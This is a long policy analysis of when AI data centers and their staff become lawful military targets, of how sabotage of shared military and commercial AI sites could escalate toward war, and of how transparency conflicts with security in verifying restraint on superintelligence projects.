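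Indirect harm counts too if the attacker could foresee it and it leads to injury, death or physical damage. Inconvenience doesn't count, and lawyers haven't settled whether a system's loss of function does. Russians' inability to order taxis during the Yandex outages probably has no legal weight. The outages also affected glucose monitors, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), and that harm might count, since a diabetic without a reliable reading can fall seriously ill. But a drone unit could hardly know that a given building supports the monitors, because operators rarely reveal which services run where.

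The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target and looking for a less harmful way to get the same result. If hackers could lock the military out of a data center, or a missile could hit only the hall that houses the military's servers, burning down the whole building might be unlawful in the ICRC's view, even if the building is a military objective. The law thus gives some support to the preference in MAIM for cyberattacks over missiles.

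### The defender's duties

Defenders have to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks. The March analysis gives three ways to do this with data centers. An armed force can stay out of centers that serve civilians, as South Korea does by using a dedicated military center. It can rent from a commercial provider but keep its equipment physically separate, such as in the self-contained modules that Amazon builds for the Pentagon. If it must share, it can at least avoid centers that support banks and health services.

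*Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that the decisions companies make in peacetime about where to put data centers and how well to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in a war. If the defender neglects its duties on siting and protection, the attacker is still bound by its own duties.

These duties mostly agree with MAIM's advice to put large data centers in remote places. They fit less well with its advice not to harden AI projects, since stronger walls and air defenses may protect the staff and the hospitals that use the site. The duties require only what is feasible, taking military considerations into account, so a government could argue that it left a site unhardened to help keep the peace, though that would be an uncomfortable argument to make after an attack had harmed civilians.

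### Revenue, future use and data

The widest disagreement is over whether an object is a lawful target if it only helps fund an enemy's war. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, targets include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which can include oil exports that pay for its army. Most states and commentators reject this, because almost everything in an economy could then become a target. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* discusses this question in relation to Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries. A refinery that also fuels tanks is a target on either view, but a data center that only earns money could be one only under the Pentagon's view.

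An enemy could use the American position against American AI companies. If an AI lab became a large source of export income and tax revenue, the enemy could cite the Pentagon's manual to justify bombing one of the lab's data centers, even one that did no military work.

Intended future use is easier to accept in principle as grounds for an attack. A commander doesn't have to wait until the enemy's missiles are inside a warehouse to strike it. But the commander needs reliable evidence that the enemy will use the building for military purposes, and the possibility of converting it is not enough. Since any large group of AI chips could soon run military software, a looser rule would make every AI data center in an enemy country a lawful target.

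Lawyers also dispute whether data is an object. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought it was not, because it is intangible. On that view, a state at war could delete the weights of a purely commercial model without attacking a civilian object, provided it broke no equipment and hurt nobody. Critics reply that losing tax records or medical files can be worse than losing a building, and the ICRC wants the law to protect essential civilian data. Whether Ukraine should have weighed the customer data that Yandex permanently lost depends on the same question. For MAIM, the majority view would leave the most important part of a rival's AI project with the least protection.

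### When engineers lose protection

Civilians who work for an AI company remain civilians, even if the company has a defense contract. Additional Protocol I protects them from direct attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC's 2009 guidance on this phrase sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or protected people. The harm must follow directly, in a single causal step or as part of a coordinated operation. The person must also be acting to help one side against the other. The United States has a somewhat broader idea of direct participation, so it could reach different conclusions in borderline cases.

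Driving ammunition to troops who are firing it meets the ICRC's conditions, but making weapons in a factory far from the fighting doesn't. The guidance would apply to AI staff roughly as follows.

| Work | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Training a general model that an armed force later buys | Protected |
| Maintaining the cooling of a data center that an armed force shares | Protected |
| Making a model less likely to refuse military questions, with no operation in view | Probably protected |
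| Adjusting target-ranking software inside a command during an air campaign | Probably open to attack while doing it |
| Serving on active duty as a reserve officer | Open to attack as a combatant |

The last row describes a realistic case. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI, as reserve lieutenant colonels. Reservists generally count as civilians until the army calls them up.

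Engineers who are protected from direct attack can still die in a lawful strike on their workplace. If a data center is a military objective, the attacker must count the technicians inside as civilians when assessing proportionality, but their presence doesn't rule out a strike. Most staff therefore face more danger from the building's status as a target than from their own legal status.

### The strikes of 2026

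Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck Amazon's data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. But the law requires an attacker to establish a target's role before striking it. The Just Security analysis found no public evidence in March that any armed force was using the three buildings, and it doubted that the United States would keep its most sensitive work outside its own territory and bases. If the buildings had no military use and there was no reliable evidence that they would, the strikes were unlawful.

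That same month, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) warned that strikes like Iran's risk being indiscriminate, while *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) allowed that commercial data centers that support military AI may sometimes be military objectives. Iran's case would be considerably stronger if American forces processed targeting data in the buildings it hit.

Iran's later threats are harder to defend. According to Georgia Tech, Iranian state media announced on March 31 that Iran would target a list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia. Under the law, an attacker must assess each building separately and can't target a company as a whole. Apple's offices don't become lawful targets because a different company's servers help an air force. The same rule applies to attacks on Iran. On March 11, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data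 center in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah. Whoever fired it needed evidence about that building, not just about the bank's owner.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the reasons that Russia and Ukraine gave for their strikes, which differ in kind. Russia's Defense Ministry said that data centers of two companies in Kyiv supplied high-speed internet to the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Legally, this is the right sort of claim, because the ministry identified particular sites and a current military use, and cutting off soldiers' communications could well be a definite advantage. But the claim may be false, and it covers only two companies. Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight by October 8, according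 to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

In the same report, President Zelensky says of the strike on Yandex's Sasovo site, "We hit back," and adds that he can't give all the details. If retaliation was the only reason, the strike was a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy obey the law. Additional Protocol I, which Ukraine has joined, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. But if Ukraine had good evidence that the Russian military was using Sasovo, the building was a military objective, and a wish to retaliate wouldn't make it an unlawful target.

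In July, Zelensky had given a military reason for a similar attack, saying that two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries supplied sanctioned components for drones. Schmitt thinks the warehouses were military objectives if this was true. The campaign against the company then grew to 21 strikes. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues against justifying such a campaign by the company's character, its contribution to the state budget or the pressure its collapse would create. The same argument would apply to treating Yandex as one target with six buildings.

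The strike on Sberbank's unfinished site at Balakovo is probably the hardest to justify, because the site was almost certainly not serving the Russian military. Ukraine would have needed reliable evidence of a plan to use it for military purposes, and a bank's need for computers does not show that such a plan existed.

### A campus with a 2% military share

Suppose two countries are at war, and one has a data center with 100,000 AI chips in a single building. That country's armed forces rent 2,000 of the chips to analyze targets. The rest serve hospitals and banks and train a commercial frontier model. The enemy knows all this and is considering a missile strike.

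Target analysis clearly contributes to military action because it feeds directly into attacks, even though the share is 2% rather than 90%.

Whether the strike offers a definite advantage depends on how easily the armed forces can replace the 2,000 chips. Losing the chips could blind an air campaign for weeks if no other site has the right software and data, but the strike would achieve very little if the work would restart at another campus within ten minutes. Under the March analysis's reasoning about data with copies elsewhere, the advantage would still be definite but count for less in the later steps. One could argue that a ten-minute delay is too trivial to be an advantage at all. In most cases, though, the strike probably meets the test, and on the majority view the whole building is then a military objective.

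The other 98% matters for proportionality. The enemy must count the technicians and any patients it can foresee dying when hospitals lose their records. Hospitals have special protection, which the Tallinn Manual extends to computers integral to their work, but it is unclear whether rented space in a commercial cloud qualifies. A day without banking counts for little unless people go hungry. The ICRC would also count the damage to the civilian chips, which would be worth billions of dollars, but the United States would not. A strike that would interrupt target analysis for ten minutes and hospital care for two days is almost certainly excessive. If an offensive depends on those 2,000 chips and the hospitals have backups, the strike may well be lawful.

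Finally, the enemy must consider less harmful methods, such as a cyberattack on the military's accounts or a strike on a network link that only the military uses, and must use one if it would work about as well.

Under these steps, the enemy can legally count M, the ordinary military gain in the earlier inequality, but not L, the loss it averts by stopping a bid for superintelligence. Yet the missile would destroy the training run anyway. An enemy that mainly wanted to disable the AI project could therefore use the military's 2% as its legal justification and treat the other chips as part of the target. The American view makes this easiest because it gives the least weight to civilian equipment. The United States also has more of that equipment to lose than any other country.

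Suppose the military moves its chips to a separate building on the same campus. Only that building is then a military objective, so the enemy may not aim at the other one, and any damage to the hospitals' servers or the training run counts as civilian harm on every view. This greatly improves protection at a modest cost. The protection is incomplete if both buildings draw on the same substation, because the substation contributes to military action just as Schmitt's power plant does. An enemy could then lawfully aim at the substation, subject to proportionality, even though its loss would also stop the training run. Full separation therefore requires separate power and cooling.

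Suppose instead that the armed forces leave the campus, and only the training run has possible military value. The building can then qualify as a military objective only by its purpose, and whether it does depends largely on what the lab has promised. In Schmitt's discussion of the Wildberries warehouses, ordinary electronics that the Russian army might someday buy were civilian, but parts already committed to military production would not be. A general model that the armed forces may license along with thousands of other customers resembles the ordinary electronics. A model that a defense ministry has ordered for its targeting system is closer to a weapon on a production line, and the site would probably be a military objective while the work continued.

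A data center that trained a military model would stop being a lawful target soon after the work ended. According to the March analysis, past training is not enough, so once the armed forces have their copy of the weights, bombing the place that produced it is generally unlawful. A site that keeps updating the model could remain a target. Under Hegseth's plan to retrain drone software nightly, the computers doing the retraining would be in military use for as long as the war lasted.

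A rival would most want to destroy a superintelligence project before it finished, which is when its military use is hardest to prove. Even in wartime, to attack lawfully the rival would need reliable evidence that the project was intended for military use, and a definite military advantage from stopping a training run that might fail anyway. The fear that the owner could do anything with a superintelligence is close to speculation, which the law does not accept as proof of intended use.

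### What a defense contract changes

In peacetime, a defense contract gives a rival no right to attack an AI lab. In wartime, the contract doesn't make the lab's offices, other data centers or staff lawful targets. That changes for a particular building when it starts doing military work, and for a particular engineer when they join an operation. An enemy's lawyers can still use a contract as evidence of intended use. A commitment to deliver a model for a weapon is good evidence, whereas a general license for government offices is weak evidence.

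Sharing computing facilities with the military therefore does more than any other military tie to make a lab's buildings lawful targets, even though weapons work would tell an intelligence analyst more about the lab's ambitions. When Meta lets the army download Llama and run it on army computers, an enemy gains no legal reason to bomb Meta's data centers. The same is true of DeepSeek if a Chinese unit installs its published model. OpenAI, by contrast, serves the Pentagon only through the cloud, which does give an enemy a legal reason to attack the data centers involved. The computers doing the military's work belong to a cloud provider, and unless it keeps them in separate buildings, its civilian customers share the risk of attack.

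## Escalation after sabotage of AI infrastructure that a military uses

A government that loses a data center to sabotage will decide what the attack meant long before any legal ruling. If the data center only trained AI models, the country loses some of its future AI capabilities. If it also helped the armed forces choose targets or move supplies, the attack weakens the country immediately, and the government now knows that someone is willing to attack it. Since the 1980s, nuclear strategists have worried about a similar problem, in which a conventional attack damages something that nuclear forces also need.

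### Entanglement

Entanglement occurs when functions that an attacker may want to treat differently share facilities or systems. An American early-warning satellite, for example, watches for nuclear missiles but can also detect conventional ones and help defenses shoot them down. In a war over Taiwan, China might disable the satellite just to get its conventional missiles through, but Washington might think a nuclear attack was coming. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes other forms. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some Russian and American ports host submarines of both kinds.

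James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment, uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike meant only to win a conventional war that hits a command or warning system shared by nuclear and conventional forces. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives four reasons why such attacks are becoming more likely or more dangerous. Non-nuclear weapons are getting better at reaching these systems, nuclear command relies more on shared equipment, the United States has cut its backups to save money, and war plans increasingly include attacks on the enemy's command systems.

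An AI campus could be entangled in the same way. One hall might train a frontier model while another sorts satellite images for target lists and a third schedules fuel deliveries. A rival who cut the power to stop the training run would also stop the military work. Most of Acton's reasons apply here, since drones and AI hackers are improving and armed forces increasingly rent their computing from companies. MAIM would provide a plan for such attacks, and they would take place in peacetime, whereas Acton's scenarios begin after a conventional war has started.

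So far, AI sites seem to combine training with conventional military work rather than nuclear command. No public evidence shows that a commercial AI campus supports nuclear warning in the United States or China. But Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

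### How an attack on one site could start a war

**The victim may mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.** An enemy planning a major offensive would want to disable the computers that help find its forces, so a government would expect an outage at a military AI site in the first hour of a war. Acton and his co-authors call the nuclear version of this mistake "misinterpreted warning".

A government is much more likely to mistake sabotage for the start of an offensive during a crisis. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that an offensive would begin by disabling its main military AI site, and that without an offensive the site has a 5% chance of failing over the same period, through an accident or limited sabotage. If the government had put the chance of an offensive at 1%, the outage should raise its estimate to about 14%. If it was in a crisis and had put the chance at 20%, the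 same outage should raise its estimate to 80%. A saboteur can't always wait for a calm period, because a rival may well start an intelligence recursion during a crisis.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might take this response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

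How officials interpret an outage also depends on their general beliefs about war, since those who think wars start deliberately will look for a purpose behind it. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) found that Russian strategists tend to assume that escalation is deliberate, and that Chinese strategic thinking has not traditionally included the idea of unintended escalation.

**The victim feels pressed to use what it has left.** In the earlier surprise-attack calculation, the threshold for striking first fell from 90% to 60% when being hit first became more harmful. Losing the AI that coordinates its air defenses could lower a government's threshold in the same way, and an 80% chance of being attacked would then favor striking first. The loss would also weaken the government's own offensive, which is a reason to wait. If that increased the harm from starting the war by a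 third, the threshold would rise from 60% to about 67%, still below 80%.

AI adds another pressure to escalate because military models become outdated. If an army lost the computers it needed for the nightly retraining that Hegseth's memo calls for, its drones would become less useful each week as the enemy adapted. Its commanders might want to use the drones while they still worked. Or they might let the drones act with less guidance from headquarters, which would remove the human decisions that seemed to limit escalation in the drone wargames.

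The nuclear version of this pressure involves what Acton and colleagues call the "damage-limitation window". American strategy includes plans to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can launch them. This requires finding mobile missiles, and if the systems for finding them began to fail, Washington might conclude that it had to act at once or lose the option. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for missile launchers, so an attack on a data center that did this work might be as alarming as an attack on the satellites. The danger could shrink if American policy changes. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense leading the Pentagon's current nuclear review, wants to de-emphasize damage limitation, according to an NBC News report cited in Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

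**An attacker may not know that a military uses the site.** Armed forces keep quiet about where their software runs, and a cloud provider can move it overnight. An attacker could correctly identify a training run without knowing that the next hall in the data center supports an air command.

Spying on AI infrastructure is also risky, because the victim may mistake it for preparation to attack. Acton and colleagues see the same danger in nuclear command networks. Once AI companies host military systems, the victim may discover the spy in the same network as its targeting software and conclude that an attack is coming.

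**Secrecy makes it harder for governments to explain their actions or warn rivals.** A government can explain a missile test or naval exercise afterward, but it can't say that covert sabotage was aimed only at a rival's AI project without admitting responsibility. The victim has a similar problem beforehand, because it can't warn rivals away from a sensitive data hall without revealing that the hall exists.

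### What governments have said

The United States has threatened nuclear retaliation for some non-nuclear attacks on its warning and command systems. Its 2018 nuclear posture review listed "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on command and warning systems, among the extreme circumstances in which the country might use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration narrowed the language in 2022 but kept the idea. In March 2026, Colby told senators that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good" and that there would be no new formal posture review (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*).

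Russia's nuclear doctrine contains a similar clause covering attacks on critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Nearly all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, but foreign experts doubt that China would keep it after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

None of these policies specifies whether a commercial data center could count as part of a warning system. Under the 2018 wording, it could if it helped provide warning. Acton thinks the American threat is disproportionate and that adversaries may dismiss it as bluster. That would be the worst result for an entangled AI site, because the attacker would discount a threat that the victim might mean.

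Governments have been more forthcoming about keeping people in charge. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* recounts that in 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. In November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, President Trump and Xi extended the principle to all major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him on a promise that "SI" would not act autonomously. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. This usage is unhelpful for a deterrence regime whose red line is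 superintelligence, because a Chinese analyst who hears that the Pentagon uses "super intelligence" has to work out whether the speaker means superintelligence or ordinary AI.

These promises address a machine that launches a war by itself, but do much less about a president who personally makes that decision in ten minutes, after the screens have gone dark. At the same summit, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they also promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no date and made no arms-control commitments.

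A direct line of communication during an incident might help more. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Jiang had proposed a military hotline for telling the other side that an AI operation was accidental or unauthorized. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such hotlines work with China. Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident, and she expects that Beijing may take days to decide on a response before anyone will talk.

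MAIM gives governments another reason to distrust the channel. A state that has just sabotaged a rival's training run would be tempted to call and say the damage was an accident. If the rival later found out, it would be less likely to believe the next call, including one about a real accident.

### Attacks on Russia's nuclear forces

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, many of them nuclear-capable bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. Five days later, Russia responded by launching more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukrainian cities. The attack was heavy but similar to others that spring.

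Acton and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Russia might respond to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear forces with limited nuclear strikes. Russia did not do so in this case, which shows that an attack on nuclear forces doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* says more generally that countries have struck systems with both nuclear and conventional roles before without starting a nuclear war.

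The raid is still weak evidence about whether a Chinese attack on an American AI campus, or an American attack on a Chinese one, would escalate. The forecast was about an American attack, which Russia might take for the first wave of an attempt to disarm it. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed the raid with a nuclear strike. The bombers had also been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine for years, so Moscow could easily see why Kyiv wanted to destroy them. Russia can also do without its bombers more easily than its submarines and land-based missiles, which the raid left untouched.

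An earlier attack is a closer example of the problem of shared warning systems. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that watches for incoming nuclear missiles. Russia again did not use nuclear weapons, but American officials were worried enough to raise the matter with Kyiv. Two such cases can't rule out a serious risk. If each attack had a 5% chance of causing nuclear use, there would still be about a 90% chance that neither did.

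Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that he was concerned about the vulnerabilities Ukraine's raid had exposed. Liang reports that in the same month, unidentified drones flew for more than a week over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to three squadrons of B-52 bombers.

### Sabotage and strikes on nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear programs are closer to MAIM in purpose, because the attacker wants to stop a project rather than win a war. The victims' responses have varied widely.

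| Target | Publicity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel announced the strike the next day | No military reply |
| Reactor in eastern Syria, 2007 | Israel kept silent until 2018 | None; Syria denied that it was a reactor and cleared the ruins |
| Natanz, Iran, April 2021 (explosion) | No official claim | Iran blamed Israel and began enriching uranium to 60% |
| Iran, from June 13, 2025 (Israeli air campaign) | Open | More than 500 missiles and about 1,000 drones over 12 days |
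| Three Iranian sites, June 22, 2025 (American bombing) | Announced by President Trump that night | 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, after advance notice |

Barnett and Scher also cite American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear program as a precedent, and it did not lead to war either.

Iraq and Syria held back partly because they were weak. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria had little hope of winning a war against Israel. Israel's silence after the 2007 strike also helped, because it let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that nothing important had happened. But silence isn't always necessary, since Israel announced the Osirak strike and Iraq still didn't retaliate.

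The two attacks of June 2025 make the most useful comparison, since Iran responded to both within ten days. Israel killed senior generals and nuclear scientists and kept bombing, so Iran had strong reason to think that its leadership and armed forces were the target. The United States bombed three nuclear sites in one night and then signaled that it wanted to stop. Iran gave a limited reply, and a ceasefire followed within two days. This supports the idea that a victim can recognize a limited attack on a project and respond in proportion. But Iran was also badly weakened by then and had good reason to avoid a longer war with the United States. The United States and Iran were at war again by March 2026.

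None of the victims in the table had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States decided against it, and nobody has tried anything similar since China tested its first bomb in 1964.

The sites attacked in past cases also contributed nothing to their countries' ability to fight. Iraq could defend itself as well after losing Osirak as before, so it could wait to respond. A country that loses an AI campus running its military's target analysis is less able to wait. Past cases therefore give some reason to expect restraint after sabotage of a site used only for training AI, but not much reason to expect it after an attack on a site the military also uses.

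### Whether silence or agreed ladders would prevent misreading

States often tolerate covert attacks because neither side wants to talk about them. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. Washington knew but kept quiet because publicity would have created pressure for a wider war. Stuxnet also ran for years without starting a war. On this view, hidden sabotage is the safest way to enforce MAIM, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of it to have "minimal diplomatic fallout".

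The argument holds for one type of sabotage. Subtly corrupting a training run affects the model but not the building's power or cooling, so the hall that the military uses keeps working. The victim's generals have no reason to panic, and its leaders can choose to stay silent. But this method, the least likely to start a war, is also among the least likely to delay the project for long if MIRI is right that developers could return to a saved copy.

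Attacks on power and cooling are more dependable, but they stop everything in the building at once. The armed forces and the site's civilian customers notice immediately, as customers did after the October strikes on Yandex, so the government can't pretend that nothing happened.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on states having announced their escalation ladders before attacks like these. This could work reasonably well for a site that only trains models, because the victim would recognize the step and know what would come next and how it could stop it.

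The paper's example escalation ladder mostly ranks attacks by method, but the victim of an attack on a shared site will also judge it by what was lost. A cyberattack on one data center counts as overt sabotage on the ladder, well below broader hostilities. A general who relied on that data center for target analysis would see an attack on the armed forces. Acton and colleagues described a similar disagreement in 2017 over an American missile-defense battery in South Korea. Chinese experts thought a wartime strike on it would be understandable and should not provoke an overreaction, whereas Americans would probably find it extremely provocative. Publishing a ladder doesn't settle such a disagreement unless both sides also agree on what each site is for.

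An aggressor could also abuse an escalation ladder. If both sides had accepted that a cyberattack on a data center might be only a warning about superintelligence, a state planning an offensive could begin with such an attack and gain some hours while its victim tried to work out the purpose. A careful state would anticipate this and trust the ladder less in a crisis, when misreading an attack is most dangerous.

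The ladder may also conflict with other safeguards. Jiang wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a firm promise to leave energy systems alone would rule out the ladder's attacks on power plants that serve data centers. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command or other strategically important infrastructure. Her rule would still allow a human to order a maiming attack.

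### Separating military computing from training

If the armed forces moved their AI work out of the buildings where models are trained and into ones with their own power and cooling, a rival could stop a training run without weakening the military. The victim would have less reason to expect a wider war and less need to act before its position got worse. The attacker would also be less likely to hit a military system it didn't know was there.

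But separation makes sabotage more tempting. In the worked example, a rival in peacetime would attack a commercial site once its suspicion reached 43%, but would attack a site that also served the military only at 71%. Moving the military out of a training site would therefore expose the site to attack by any rival whose suspicion lay between those levels. Suppose that a shared site has a 4% chance of being attacked in a given year, and that half of such attacks would lead to war. The yearly risk of war is then 2%. If separation reduced the chance of war after an attack from one half to one tenth, attacks would have to become five times as likely to bring the risk back to 2%. Separation therefore probably lowers the risk of war, but it does so by making maiming attacks safer to carry out. Supporters of MAIM should welcome that, since their threat is more believable when carrying it out is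 less dangerous, but the owner of the training site may object because the site is more likely to be attacked.

Governments have already faced this choice with nuclear forces. According to Acton and colleagues, China mixed its nuclear and conventional forces for other reasons, but later found that doing so might protect the conventional ones and became reluctant to separate them. Russia's nuclear and conventional forces share bases mainly for economic and administrative reasons, and the cost of moving them is a barrier to separation. The Atlantic Council calls the benefit of mixing "deterrence through entanglement", meaning that an enemy leaves a site alone because hitting it is too risky.

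The same motives apply to AI. Armed forces share commercial sites because the newest chips are there and because a separate site costs more and might stand half empty in peacetime. A government hiding a superintelligence project would have the most to lose from separation. Those who would gain include a government that had no such project and mainly feared a mistaken attack on its armed forces, and the banks and hospitals that rent space in the same buildings. These tenants have little say unless they can take their business elsewhere.

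A cheaper measure would be a backup site that could take over the armed forces' most urgent work within minutes. Acton recommends command systems that can better withstand incidental attacks, and a state can build them without waiting for an agreement. The backup would protect the military's work but not the training run, so it would reduce the pressure to retaliate while leaving the AI project exposed, as MAIM requires. The measure would fail if the backup were on another shared campus and the rival attacked that campus too.

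States could at least keep nuclear warning and command away from every site that trains frontier models. This should require little change, since those functions apparently aren't there now, and it would prevent the worst mistake, in which sabotage of a training site also disrupts nuclear warning or command. A government could then announce that none of its training sites has a nuclear role. Rivals would have some reason to believe this, because the announcement gives up a form of protection. A claim that a training site supports nuclear warning would be much less credible, because it would protect the site whether or not it was true.

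## Classified AI and the openness that mutual restraint needs

A government that wants rivals to leave its data centers alone has to convince them that it isn't building a superintelligence there. But its armed forces want to hide from other countries which models they use, what they use them for, and where the computers are. If both kinds of work run on similar chips, sometimes in the same building, an inspection that reassured a rival could also reveal how the armed forces fight. Spying can replace some inspections, but it also causes alarm and leads to mistakes.

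### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races cost both sides money that they could save by agreeing on limits, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the main obstacle is that inspectors would also see things other than what they came to check. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

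In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements:

1. Monitoring must reveal cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay.
2. The information that the monitor gains must not help it so much in a war or arms race that it would rather break the agreement and exploit the advantage.

More access makes cheating easier to catch but the host's security harder to protect. If catching cheating requires more access than the host can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would gain from one.

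If one ignores the discounting of future payoffs, the first requirement says that a state will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λ·G − k

where

- λ is the chance that secret work succeeds within a given period;
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded;
- S is what the cheater loses if the agreement collapses;
- G is what it gains from success;
- k is the cost of the work.

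Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20 and k is 2. If success is worth 100, the monitor needs a one-in-three chance of catching the cheater in each period. If success is worth 200, it needs a chance of about 89%. Above 220, even certain detection isn't enough, because the project may succeed before anyone can react. A superintelligence would be unusually valuable, so limiting its development would take much better monitoring than limiting tanks. A believable threat of sabotage would help by increasing S.

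Iraq shows what happens when the host can't meet the second requirement. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman report that nearly all the obstruction concerned places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. A defense ministry that turned inspectors away from an AI site to protect its target lists could likewise appear to be hiding a violation.

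MAIM avoids part of this problem. A state that accepts the regime has already accepted that rivals could disable its largest training run, so it loses little if an inspector learns where the cooling pumps are. But it hasn't accepted that rivals could disable its air defenses, so inspections are much easier to accept at a site with no military work.

### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why with two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how the technology looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low. The second property is integration, or how widely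 armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, each inspection risks exposing more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since the 1970s | Modest prospects, as with warships, which states checked by spying |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, as with nuclear technology, which needs intrusive inspections | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons and recent drones |

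Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had major verification problems. A technology can also move into the dead zone, as satellites did. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and companies had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

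Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, but AI isn't one of their 24 cases, so they are forecasting from their theory. Their forecast also concerns limits on military AI, which MAIM permits; MAIM forbids only bids for superintelligence. It therefore depends on how easily an outsider can tell such a bid from everything else, including weapons. By that standard, different uses of AI belong in different places.

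| Technology | Telling it from a superintelligence bid | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Easy | High |
| Military models in daily use | Hard | Very high |
| Large training runs | Easy to find, hard to judge | Low at a dedicated site, high at one that armed forces share |

Drones are very hard to limit by agreement because many military drones look like civilian ones. But MAIM doesn't require inspecting them, since neither drones nor the factories that make them resemble a superintelligence project.

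Military models are the hardest to open to a rival's inspection. A model that sorts satellite images can run on the same chips, in the same racks, as one that designs its own successor. Inspectors could tell the two apart by reading the prompts and answers, but they would also learn what the armed forces are looking for. Intelligence officers, supply planners and hackers may use the same model, so a single inspection could expose a great deal about their work too.

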